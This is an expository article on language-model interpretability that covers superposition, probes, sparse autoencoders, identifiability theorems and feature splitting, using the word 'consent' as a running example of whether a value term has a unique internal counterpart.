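# Superposition, feature splitting and whether a value word has a unique counterpart inside a language model

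## The question, and how language models store concepts

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a trained model, and much of it tries to match internal quantities to words that people already have. A language model produces text by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and some quantity in that arithmetic may correspond to "this passage is in French" or "the next reply will be a refusal". Value words are harder to match, but matching them matters in practice because developers use them in the documents that shape their models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in *Claude's Constitution* the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and they say the text plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes its counterpart, the Model Spec, as a written set of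 rules, values and behavioural expectations.

Suppose a document of this kind includes the rule "respect people's consent", and a researcher wants to know whether anything in the trained model corresponds to the word "consent". She gathers passages in which somebody consents and passages in which nobody does, then looks for a number inside the model that is high on the first set and low on the second, and finds one. A colleague using another method finds a different number that sorts the passages equally well. A third tool returns several numbers, including one that rises for permission for surgery, another for clicking through a website's terms, and another for sexual consent. Each of these is a candidate variable, meaning that it could reasonably be the internal correlate of "consent", the one variable inside the model that corresponds to the word. The question is whether any fact determines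 which candidate is the right one.

### Activations, directions and neurons

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this process as a running total, in which each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. The list that a layer computes for a piece of text is called an activation.

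An activation of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and an activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, where the same geometry applies. A direction is a line through that space. To find how far an activation extends along a direction, one multiplies the activation's numbers by the direction's, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The activation (3, 1), for example, extends 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Any direction therefore gives a single number for any text. A researcher who announces a "consent direction" is proposing that number as the candidate for the word's counterpart inside the model.

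The simplest directions are the axes, one for each entry in the list. Where a nonlinear function acts on every entry separately, researchers call the entries neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven language models for more than 100 properties, using classifiers restricted to a small number of neurons. In early layers, they needed combinations of neurons to recover many of the properties. In middle layers, they found what looked like dedicated neurons for some higher-level properties of the context.

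Researchers usually call what they are looking for a "feature", but they disagree on what the word means. Barez and colleagues require a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally matters to its expression. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) count any subspace as a feature and leave its meaning as a separate empirical question. Their paper, *Position*, argues for stating interpretability claims in the language of causal inference. To begin with, "feature" will be used here in a neutral sense, for a property that researchers take a model to represent internally. Whether a feature must also be natural, useful or the only one of its kind is part of the dispute.

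### More features than dimensions

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. Two numbers describe a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

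Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an even smaller case, with three directions in a plane at 120° to each other. As an illustration, the directions could stand for consent, French and cooking. The activation is the sum of the directions for whichever of these concepts are present in the text.

| Present in the text | Activation | Reading for consent | Reading for French | Reading for cooking |
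|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Consent and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the two false readings are negative, so a network can recover the true feature exactly by applying a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. In the second row both true features come back at half strength. In the third row all three features cancel, so the network can't distinguish a French recipe that discusses consent from a text with none of the three. If each feature appears independently in one text in a hundred, all three appear together in one text in a million. The arrangement therefore causes few errors when features are sparse, meaning rarely present.

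Extra dimensions make the overlap cheaper still. Shi and colleagues give the classical floor: among *d* directions of unit length in *m* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((*d* − *m*) / (*m*(*d* − 1))),

where the overlap is the size of the reading that one direction produces along the other. Three directions in two dimensions give 0.5, as in the table. For 100,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions the floor is about 0.015. A trained network need not get down to the floor, but the formula shows how little interference the geometry forces on it.

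Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features that lie along the axes of two neurons are both rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, as Shi and colleagues point out, but the features are still at right angles and do not outnumber the neurons.

Superposition does not by itself give a word more than one counterpart. In the toy networks, every stored feature has exactly one direction, which the experimenters can look up in the network's weights. Finding a counterpart for "consent" in a language model is harder. Researchers have no list of the model's features beforehand, and they cannot read the features off the axes if the features share dimensions. They must estimate the features and their directions together, and the methods for doing so rest on different assumptions.

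### Probes and sparse autoencoders

One method starts from the word. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off activations. She labels a set of texts, records the activation *h* for each, and fits a direction *w* and an offset *b* so that

P(label = yes) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is high for the texts labelled yes and low for the rest. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

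Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, built probes for a concept close to consent, the norms that govern when it is appropriate to pass on private information. They wrote 500 matched pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a consulting specialist or at a dinner party. In each of four models, the probe at the best layer perfectly separated appropriate from inappropriate sharing. Wang and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences vary most. On an outside benchmark, that direction scored 0.43, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three directions chosen the same way scored 0.77 together.

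They conclude that no single direction captures the privacy norm. That seems too strong, because a probe of the form above is itself a single direction, and theirs scored up to 0.84 on the benchmark despite being fitted only to the artificial pairs. The second recipe, as they describe it, also begins by subtracting the average difference, which is where one would expect to find a signal common to all the pairs. The results do show that two sensible recipes for "the privacy direction" produce different directions, and that one of them is no better than chance on new material.

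An accurate probe also doesn't establish that a model represents the concept being probed. Joshi and colleagues, using refusal as their example, argue that a researcher with such a probe can say that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model represents refusal there, since the layer might carry some other property that correlates with it.

The other main method starts from the activations and brings in words last. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that researchers train to rebuild activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero:

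*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ).

The decoder multiplies each entry of *z* by a direction of its own and adds up the results to get a reconstruction *ĥ*. One entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its level of activity, is a latent. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss small, on average over a large body of text:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₙ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every unit of activity and so pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents. An SAE could lower the penalty without using fewer latents by shrinking all its activity levels and lengthening its directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*, with *k* typically between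 32 and 150.

The researcher chooses both λ, which sets the penalty on activity, and *n*, the dictionary size. Barez and colleagues list reported sizes from two to sixteen times the length of the activation, depending on the layer. The choice of size matters because a larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting.

The loss has no term for consent or any other concept. A person or another language model adds the word afterwards, by reading the passages on which a latent is most active and proposing a label. The label may fit very well, but Joshi and colleagues insist that an interpretable latent need not be unique, and a second dictionary might rebuild the same activations from different parts that are just as easy to label.

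### Four things that could be unique

"The model has exactly one variable for consent" is ambiguous. It could mean that only one component, such as a particular layer or neuron, carries consent, or that only one direction in activation space gives the right readings. It could also be about the variable itself, a function that assigns a value to every text, regardless of which direction or component carries it. Or it could be about the extension, the set of cases that count as consent.

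Even in a layer with three neurons, a concept can have a unique counterpart in one sense but not in another. Suppose the first and third neurons are both 1 if somebody in the text agreed freely and 0 otherwise, while the second is 1 whenever somebody agreed, under pressure or not. The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) then give identical readings on every text. Free agreement therefore has one variable and one extension, but two neurons and infinitely many directions. Now suppose the researcher's collection has no texts in which someone gives in to pressure. All three neurons agree on the remaining texts, so these support a single extension, but the layer still contains two variables, which will differ on any text where someone is coerced into agreeing. If she only wants to know which layer to look in, the answer is unique with or without the coerced texts.

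Shi and colleagues make one of these distinctions when they rank claims about features. They note that a decoder may recover a feature's values accurately while the directions that produced the activations stay unidentified. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) separates the "where" of an explanation from its "what" and counts both in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The search found 85 parts of the network that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly when run alone. For each part, there were on average 535.8 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with the activations. The extension of XOR, meaning the set of inputs that make it true, was never in doubt, but it determined neither where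 the network computed XOR nor which intermediate variables it used.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, which are large and also compute many functions. In the toy networks, the number of explanations rose steeply with network size but fell when one network had to compute several functions at once. Méloux and colleagues grant that the problem might lessen in larger models, but they think someone would have to demonstrate this.

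### Missing evidence and missing facts

When two candidates fit everything the researcher has observed, the problem may be underdetermination, meaning there is an answer but the evidence does not reveal it, or indeterminacy, meaning there is no answer.

Without the coerced cases, the three-neuron layer is an example of ordinary underdetermination, since a single new text would distinguish the second neuron from the first. Joshi and colleagues compare a magnetised iron filing with an unmagnetised one. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but anyone with a magnet can. The differences a researcher can find depend on the interactions available to her, and adding one interaction may be enough to reveal a difference.

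But suppose she has run every possible test and knows every weight in the model, and two variables still remain. They differ only on cases like an employee who agrees because the request came from her boss. If competent speakers are also divided about whether that is consent, and nothing else about the word or the model decides it, then the matter is indeterminate and there is nothing left for an experiment to discover. A tie in the evidence, even a permanent one, shows only underdetermination. Anyone who claims indeterminacy must also argue that nothing outside the evidence breaks the tie. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

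Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and assumptions determine it uniquely, normally ignoring trivial differences such as the order in which the variables are listed. A tie between the first and third neurons of the imaginary layer is similarly harmless if both have exactly the same effect on later layers. The choice between the first and second neurons does matter, because a model that relies on the second will treat a coerced yes as consent.

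A realist about the internal correlate of "consent" holds that one candidate is the right one, even if nobody can find out which. On a deflationary view, saying that a model has a variable for consent means only that some internal pattern is good enough for predicting and controlling how the model handles consent, and several patterns may qualify. A supervaluationist accepts that more than one pairing of word and variable is consistent with everything that determines the word's meaning, and counts a statement about "the consent variable" as true only if it holds on all of them.

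## Mathematical results on when a decomposition is unique

Two different dictionaries may be able to rebuild the same activations from different parts. Identifiability theory gives conditions under which only one set of parts is possible.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, apply it to tools such as SAEs. An explanation *M* of a model's activations has two parts in their framework. One is a distribution over concepts, which gives how often each concept occurs, how strongly, and together with which others. The other is a rule that turns any set of concept values into an activation. Together they imply a distribution of activations, *P*(*M*), which a researcher with unlimited data would know exactly. Explanations that imply the same distribution form an equivalence class, because no amount of data about the activations can separate them.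 *M* is identifiable within a set of explanations if, for every *M*′ in the set,

*P*(*M*) = *P*(*M*′) implies *M* ~ *M*′,

where ~ means that the two differ only in harmless ways. Identifiability therefore depends on which rivals the researcher is willing to consider, and she can always get uniqueness by assuming the rivals away.

### When dictionary learning recovers the true components

Squires and Ravikumar prove that, under fairly general conditions, every rival explanation comes from recoding the original concepts, for example by replacing two concepts with their sum and difference. The remaining ambiguity is the set of recodings for which the new concepts and the new rule still satisfy everything the researcher assumed about concepts and the rule.

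Suppose a researcher assumes that activations are a linear function of concept values, and that no two sets of concept values produce the same activation. She can then recode the concepts with any invertible matrix and still satisfy both assumptions. If she also assumes that the concepts are statistically independent and have equal variance, she rules out most of these matrices, but every rotation is still allowed when all the concepts are normally distributed. If at most one concept is normally distributed, she can only change the concepts' order and signs. The added assumptions narrow the possible recodings even if the activations stay the same.

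In dictionary learning, the classical problem behind SAEs, the concept directions and values are unique up to order and scale if four conditions hold. First, each activation is exactly a weighted sum of concept directions. Second, at most *s* concepts are present at once. Third, every combination of *s* concepts occurs, with values spread over the whole range. Fourth, the spark of the dictionary is greater than 2*s*. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others.

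A spark above 2*s* guarantees uniqueness because it means that any 2*s* directions are linearly independent. If two different sets of *s* concepts produced the same activation, subtracting one weighted sum from the other would give zero, so the directions involved, at most 2*s* of them, would be linearly dependent. The three directions at 120° in a plane, used earlier for consent, French and cooking, have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only one concept at a time. Uniqueness fails with two, because consent plus French gives (0.5, 0.87), which is also cooking with a value of −1.

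The usual class of SAE models leaves out the spark condition and so does not guarantee a unique decomposition, as Squires and Ravikumar note, though a researcher can run checks on a dictionary after training. A single redundant latent is enough to break the condition, even in high dimensions, where random directions meet it easily. Directions drawn at random in 4,000 dimensions have a spark of 4,001, far more than twice the 150 latents that an SAE might use at once. But if a dictionary contains two directions at right angles, *p* and *m*, adding the diagonal between them, (*p* + *m*)/√2, lowers the spark to 3. The activation *p* + 2*m* can then be described with two latents in two ways, as one unit of *p* and two of *m*, or as √2 units of the diagonal and one of *m*. If *p* is the latent for consent, it is active only in the first description.

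The requirement that every combination of concepts occurs is a bigger obstacle for a word like "consent". Medical consent never occurs without consent, so including any concept for what makes consent medical violates the requirement, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee a unique decomposition.

### A worked example of splitting

Let *p* (for permission) be the direction for consent, *m* the direction for what makes consent medical, and *d* the direction for what makes it consent to data use. These are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The model produces the activations *p*, *p* + *m* and *p* + *d* equally often. By stipulation, there is one direction for consent in general, and every activation has a component of exactly 1 along it.

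Two dictionaries with three latents each can reconstruct these activations perfectly. The separate dictionary has the latents *p*, *m* and *d*. The merged dictionary has *p*, (*p* + *m*)/√2 and (*p* + *d*)/√2, where the √2 scales the last two directions to length one. Since both reconstruct the activations without error, only the L1 penalty on the latents' total activity distinguishes them.

| Text | Activation | Separate dictionary | L1 cost | Merged dictionary | L1 cost |
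|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain consent | *p* | 1 of *p* | 1 | 1 of *p* | 1 |
| Medical consent | *p* + *m* | 1 of *p*, 1 of *m* | 2 | √2 of (*p* + *m*)/√2 | 1.41 |
| Consent to data use | *p* + *d* | 1 of *p*, 1 of *d* | 2 | √2 of (*p* + *d*)/√2 | 1.41 |
| Average | | | 1.67 | | 1.28 |

The reduction is the difference between the combined length of two sides of a square and the length of its diagonal. Because the merged dictionary has a lower loss, an SAE trained to minimise this loss will end up closer to it. The latent with direction *p* will then be active on plain consent and inactive on medical consent and consent to data use. An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern by computing the latent's activity as ReLU(*p*·*h* − *m*·*h* − *d*·*h*), which is 1 for plain consent and 0 for the other two.

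The frequencies don't affect the ranking, since every medical or data text saves 0.59. The SAE variant that keeps only the *k* largest entries would not rank the separate dictionary first either, because only the merged dictionary works with *k* = 1 and the two are tied with *k* = 2.

The merged dictionary depends on *m* never appearing alone. If the model also produced the activation *m* by itself, the dictionary would need a fourth latent to rebuild it, because latents can only add and so cannot subtract *p*. With a dictionary of fixed size, the pressure to merge is therefore strongest where one concept occurs only inside another.

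### Why hierarchies split

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, turns this into a general condition, without assuming anything about how the activations arose. He studies the loss itself and leaves out the constraints that a particular encoder imposes. If no small change to a dictionary and its activity levels can lower the loss, then each latent *k* must satisfy

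−cos **θ**ₖ ∈ conv{ **z̄**⁽ⁱ⁾ / |min **z̄**| : *z*ₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 }.

The left side is the list of negated cosines between the direction of latent *k* and every direction in the dictionary. The right side uses only the texts *i* on which latent *k* is inactive. Each of these texts gives a point whose coordinates are how far each latent's activity is from its average, on a scale where an inactive latent scores −1. The symbol conv denotes the smallest region that contains all these points and everything between them.

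This is easy to check for a pair of latents. The negative of their cosine must lie between the lowest and highest scores that one latent reaches while the other is inactive. In Dorrell's example, the latents are "dog" and "labrador". Whenever "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is also inactive and scores −1. The negative of the cosine must therefore be −1, so the cosine is 1 and the two latents would have to share a direction. An optimal dictionary can therefore never contain two distinct latents if one is active only when the other is.

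To apply the test to the consent example, suppose that half of all texts contain no consent and the rest divide evenly among the three kinds. In the separate dictionary, *m* always scores −1 while *p* is inactive, but the directions are at right angles, so their cosine is 0 and the dictionary fails the test. In the merged dictionary, the medical latent scores −1 or 5 while *p* is inactive, and the required value, −0.71, lies between these scores.

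A dictionary can avoid a forbidden hierarchy in two ways. Feature splitting leaves no broad latent, while absorption keeps a latent that looks broad but is inactive wherever a narrower latent is active. Dorrell treats absorption as a special case of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". The latent *p* in the merged dictionary fits this description, and its accurate label would be "consent that is neither medical nor about data".

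Strongly correlated concepts can still meet the condition for a unique decomposition if, when one is switched off, the others can range from their lowest to their highest values. Mutually exclusive categories also meet it, provided each is absent from at least half of the texts.

A second condition concerns what a small dictionary may leave out. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but no room for one for "labrador", the "dog" latent has to tilt towards the "labrador" direction, which cannot simply remain in the reconstruction error. In the consent example, a dictionary with a single latent and no penalty would do best with roughly 0.89*p* + 0.33*m* + 0.33*d*, about 27° away from *p*. The size of the dictionary therefore affects both when a "consent" latent is active and its direction.

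Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on the eighth block of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. He tested 3,700 sufficiently active latents, about 14 million pairs, and found no violations on the kind of web text used in training. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words, which are rare in English text, was active so widely on French pages that it was active wherever a certain grammatical latent was. A dictionary that is optimal for one collection of texts may therefore not be optimal for another, even for the same model.

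Adding latents does not fix the problem. If two latents are active on the same text, a third latent pointing straight at the activation can rebuild it with a lower sparsity penalty, again because the diagonal is shorter than the two sides combined. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary gives each ray of data its own latent, where a ray is a half-line starting from the fixed offset that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. Activations on the same ray differ only in strength and can share a latent, and those very close to the offset need none. The merged dictionary is already at this limit, with one latent for each of its three rays. Real activations rarely share a ray, so their limit is close to one latent per data point. Dorrell describes the very wide setting as unrealistic, so the result is better read as a sign of how dictionaries tend to change as they grow than as a description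 of any real one.

### Features with more than one dimension

Hierarchy is one cause of splitting, and the shape of a feature can be another. In some models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which spans a plane rather than a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that each feature occupies its own *D*-dimensional subspace, that few features are active at once, and that the subspaces are nearly at right angles. They ask how many latents an SAE needs to cover one feature.

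If each activation can use at most *k* latents, with *k* smaller than *D*, the number of latents must be at least

*C*(*t*/ε)^((*D* − *k*)/*k*),

where *t* is the length of the activations, ε the largest error allowed, and *C* a constant that depends on neither. Once *k* reaches *D*, the exponent is zero and *D* latents are enough. Geometry alone therefore doesn't force an SAE to split a plane, since two latents at right angles can describe every point in it.

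Because of the penalty, the correct dictionary is not a minimum of the loss. Suppose it contains exactly *D* latents at right angles that span the feature's subspace. The penalty, with weight λ, shrinks the activity of each active latent by λ, so when all *D* are active the remaining error has length λ√*D*. A single latent pointing in the direction of the activation would leave an error of only λ. Dalili and Mahdavi use this gap to construct a continuous path from the correct dictionary to one with a strictly lower loss, by rotating a spare latent into the space between the others.

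They argue that the process continues until there are on the order of (*t*/λ)^(*D* − 1) latents. If *t* is ten times λ, that means roughly ten latents for a plane and a hundred for a three-dimensional feature, up to a constant. Dorrell's analysis implies that the process never quite stops on a perfect circle, because an activation between two latents always leaves an error slightly longer than λ, which a new latent could reduce. The gains soon become tiny, however, and in both results one feature turns into many nearly parallel latents.

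Their remedy is to make each unit of the dictionary a block of several directions and to penalize each block as a whole. They prove that, for a single feature considered alone and blocks at least as large as the feature, every best solution uses one block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. Best solutions can differ only in which block they use and in a rotation within that subspace. In tests on GPT-2, average absorption was 6.6% with the new method, against 37.2% for a standard SAE trained on twice as much text.

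If consent has several dimensions, such as how freely someone agreed and how much they understood, this theorem would guarantee a unique consent subspace but not a unique direction within it, because the axes of the subspace could still be rotated. The theorem also assumes that consent occupies a subspace of its own, which is part of what a researcher would want to establish.

### Changes of basis

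Even a perfect dictionary leaves the coordinates open. Let *R* be any invertible matrix, and suppose an engineer rewrites a model so that one layer outputs *Rh* where it used to output *h*. If the next layer multiplies its input by the weights *W*, she replaces *W* with *WR*⁻¹. Then

(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*,

and the rest of the model receives the same numbers as before. Its behaviour is identical on every text, although every activation at that layer has changed.

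A probe's reading stays the same after the change if the researcher replaces its direction *w* with (*R*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*. Cosines between directions can change. Suppose a model represents consent along (1, 0) and French along (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The matrix that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*, *y*) moves French to (1, 1) and leaves consent in place, so the cosine becomes 0.71. If every invertible matrix were allowed, a researcher could therefore learn nothing about the model's behaviour from the angle between two concepts.

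Normalisation layers greatly restrict which linear changes of coordinates leave a model's output unchanged. In most language models, each layer normalises the running total of activations before using it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. An engineer can fold the gains into the weights that follow, which leaves only the division. The division depends only on the activation's length, so a rotation or reflection doesn't affect it, as long as the engineer applies the same one wherever layers write to or read from the running total. Stretching some directions more than others would change the length by a different factor for each text, and no fixed matrix in the next layer could undo that. The division cancels a stretch that is equal in all directions, apart from the small effect of a constant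 added to prevent division by zero.

LayerNorm, an older version, first subtracts the average of the activation's entries from each entry. This removes the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, …, 1). A permitted rotation must leave that direction in place, but the removed part can change in any way.

Rotations, reflections and uniform stretching all preserve cosines, so comparing directions by cosine within a single model's running total is better founded than the freedom to change basis first suggests, with some reservations. In a model with LayerNorm, researchers should first remove the part of each direction that LayerNorm discards, since it can alter the cosine without affecting anything the model does. The gains, which rescale each coordinate separately, can also change the cosine. Directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but gains of 1 and 3 turn them into (1,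 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine is −0.8, and each layer has its own gains. Two separately trained models share no axes, so a low cosine between their "consent" directions is uninformative until researchers align the two spaces.

Other parts of the model allow different changes. ReLU neurons can be reordered or rescaled by a positive factor without changing the output, but mixing them would change it. Attention heads copy information from one token to another. In their standard design, the copied vector passes through two weight matrices with no normalisation in between, so the first can include any invertible matrix if the second includes its inverse. Cosines between these vectors therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of matrix.

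### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places these difficulties in a wider framework. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar problem in BERT, an early language model. Probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of the model with random weights.

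The paper separates four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error occurs when the answer varies with the sample of texts, the random starting point or the settings of the method, or when the researcher has not corrected for running many tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a single direction would fit a circular feature.
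- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- In a mismatch between estimand and claim, the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for instance when she reports decodability as computation.

The paper describes an interpretability task by three choices: the questions an explanation should answer, the explanations allowed, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring harmless symmetries such as rotations. More data reduces estimation error but can't make a non-identifiable task identifiable. When several explanations tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting the whole equivalence class rather than an arbitrary member.

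Explanations tie for two main reasons. The first is underspecification, where many explanations predict the same observations. It mainly affects probes and SAEs, and the usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations. The second is overdetermination, where the model contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects experiments that intervene on a model, and the remedy is to ask more questions, usually by intervening in more specific ways.

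The paper's example of overdetermination has an input *X* that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Three parts of this network reproduce its behaviour on their own: *A*, *B*, and both together. Preferring the smallest part leaves a tie between *A* and *B*, and since swapping them changes nothing about the network, no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Forcing one node to 1 shows that both belong in the explanation, because the output becomes 1 whatever the input is, and an explanation that mentions only the other node fails to predict this. How often language models contain such duplicates is an empirical question.

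In the consent example, the separate and merged dictionaries reconstruct equally well. Applying the remedy for underspecification by adding the sparsity penalty breaks the tie, but it selects the dictionary without a general latent for consent, even though the example contains such a component by construction. A penalty can therefore produce a unique answer that is wrong. The same is true of simplicity or any other tie-breaker, unless there is independent reason to think that the model's own organisation follows it.

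### From the dictionary back to the model

Suppose a researcher trains a large SAE and finds latents for surgical consent, sexual consent and consent to cookies, but none for consent in general. This would be only weak evidence that the model has no general notion of consent. The results of Dorrell and of Dalili and Mahdavi imply that an SAE with this loss would tend to split consent even if the model had a single direction for it, so the finding is about as likely whether or not the model has a general notion. For the same reason, the finding is no evidence that the model does have one.

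The theorems also describe ideal solutions that real SAEs may not reach. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and he derives them without an encoder. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof of splitting covers a single feature whose activations are spread evenly over a sphere. A trained SAE might split features less than these results predict because training stopped early, or more because of its encoder. Experiments that vary the dictionary's size and initialization can measure how much splitting occurs.

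Guarantees of uniqueness are reassuring only if their assumptions hold for the activations in question, or if someone has proved that small violations do little harm, as Shi and colleagues point out. A researcher can test some of the assumptions, for example by checking the spark of small groups of latents. But a good reconstruction doesn't show whether the model's activations are sums of a few separate concepts, since the merged dictionary also gives a perfect reconstruction.

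In the consent example, no single latent in the merged dictionary represents consent in general, but a weighted sum of latents does. The activity of latent *p* plus 1/√2 times the combined activity of the other two equals 1 for all three kinds of consent. Leaving the data latent out of the sum gives a variable for consent that ignores permission to use data, and the dictionary can express it just as easily. Choosing between the two variables requires information beyond the reconstruction and the penalty, such as how people use the word "consent" or which sum the rest of the model depends on.

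## Experiments that vary the size and starting point of the dictionary

Early results suggested that the latents an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. If activations had one correct decomposition and SAEs reliably found it, a researcher could enlarge the dictionary, or start training from different random numbers, and recover the same latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts two of these early results. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it split into three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for stretches that encode plain text. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, working on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found that a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller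 one lacked.

The base64 result suggests that dictionaries of different sizes describe the same things at different levels of detail. The result on chemical elements suggests that small dictionaries also leave things out. If so, a researcher who finds no latent for "consent" may have trained an SAE that was too small.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They asked whether an SAE of any size finds canonical units, meaning a unique, complete set whose members cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary from 768 latents up to 98,304, and added two published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

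Their method, stitching, copies a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary. They call this a reconstruction latent and swap it in for its counterparts instead of adding it. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sort the latents by direction. For GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. For Gemma, the threshold is 0.4. When tested individually, latents below the threshold tended to reduce the error.

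Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest, and adding all of them to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these latents was active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On text where this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary.

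Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but it is harder to tell whether the large ones are. The error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.21 at 49,152 and 1.14 at 98,304, so the dictionary was not obviously complete at any of these sizes. The falling error does not prove that concepts were still missing, because by Dorrell's analysis, extra latents can keep lowering the loss after every concept has a latent, by splitting existing latents.

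Some reconstruction latents had split off from a single broader latent, as in the base64 example. Others resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as blue square, with only one active at a time. A latent for medical consent could likewise come from dividing consent into kinds or from combining consent with medicine, and its label would be the same either way.

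### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary to test whether its latents can be broken down further. This meta-SAE takes each latent's direction as input and approximates it with a few entries from a much smaller dictionary. For one GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 directions, a meta-SAE with 2,304 entries explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four entries for each.

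The 55% figure is far higher than chance would produce. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and by a rough calculation the best four out of 2,304 random directions would account for about 5% of another random direction. Fitting the entries to the data would raise the 5% somewhat, but not close to 55%.

Many of the decompositions also make sense. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe the latents and the entries. They then gave the model the descriptions of the entries used for one latent and had it pick out that latent from five. It was right 73% of the time on a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers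 were latents chosen at random, so the model seldom had to distinguish between similar latents, such as ones for Einstein and Max Planck.

The entries closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with that SAE's latents made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Large dictionaries therefore contain many latents that a smaller dictionary can approximate by combining its own latents.

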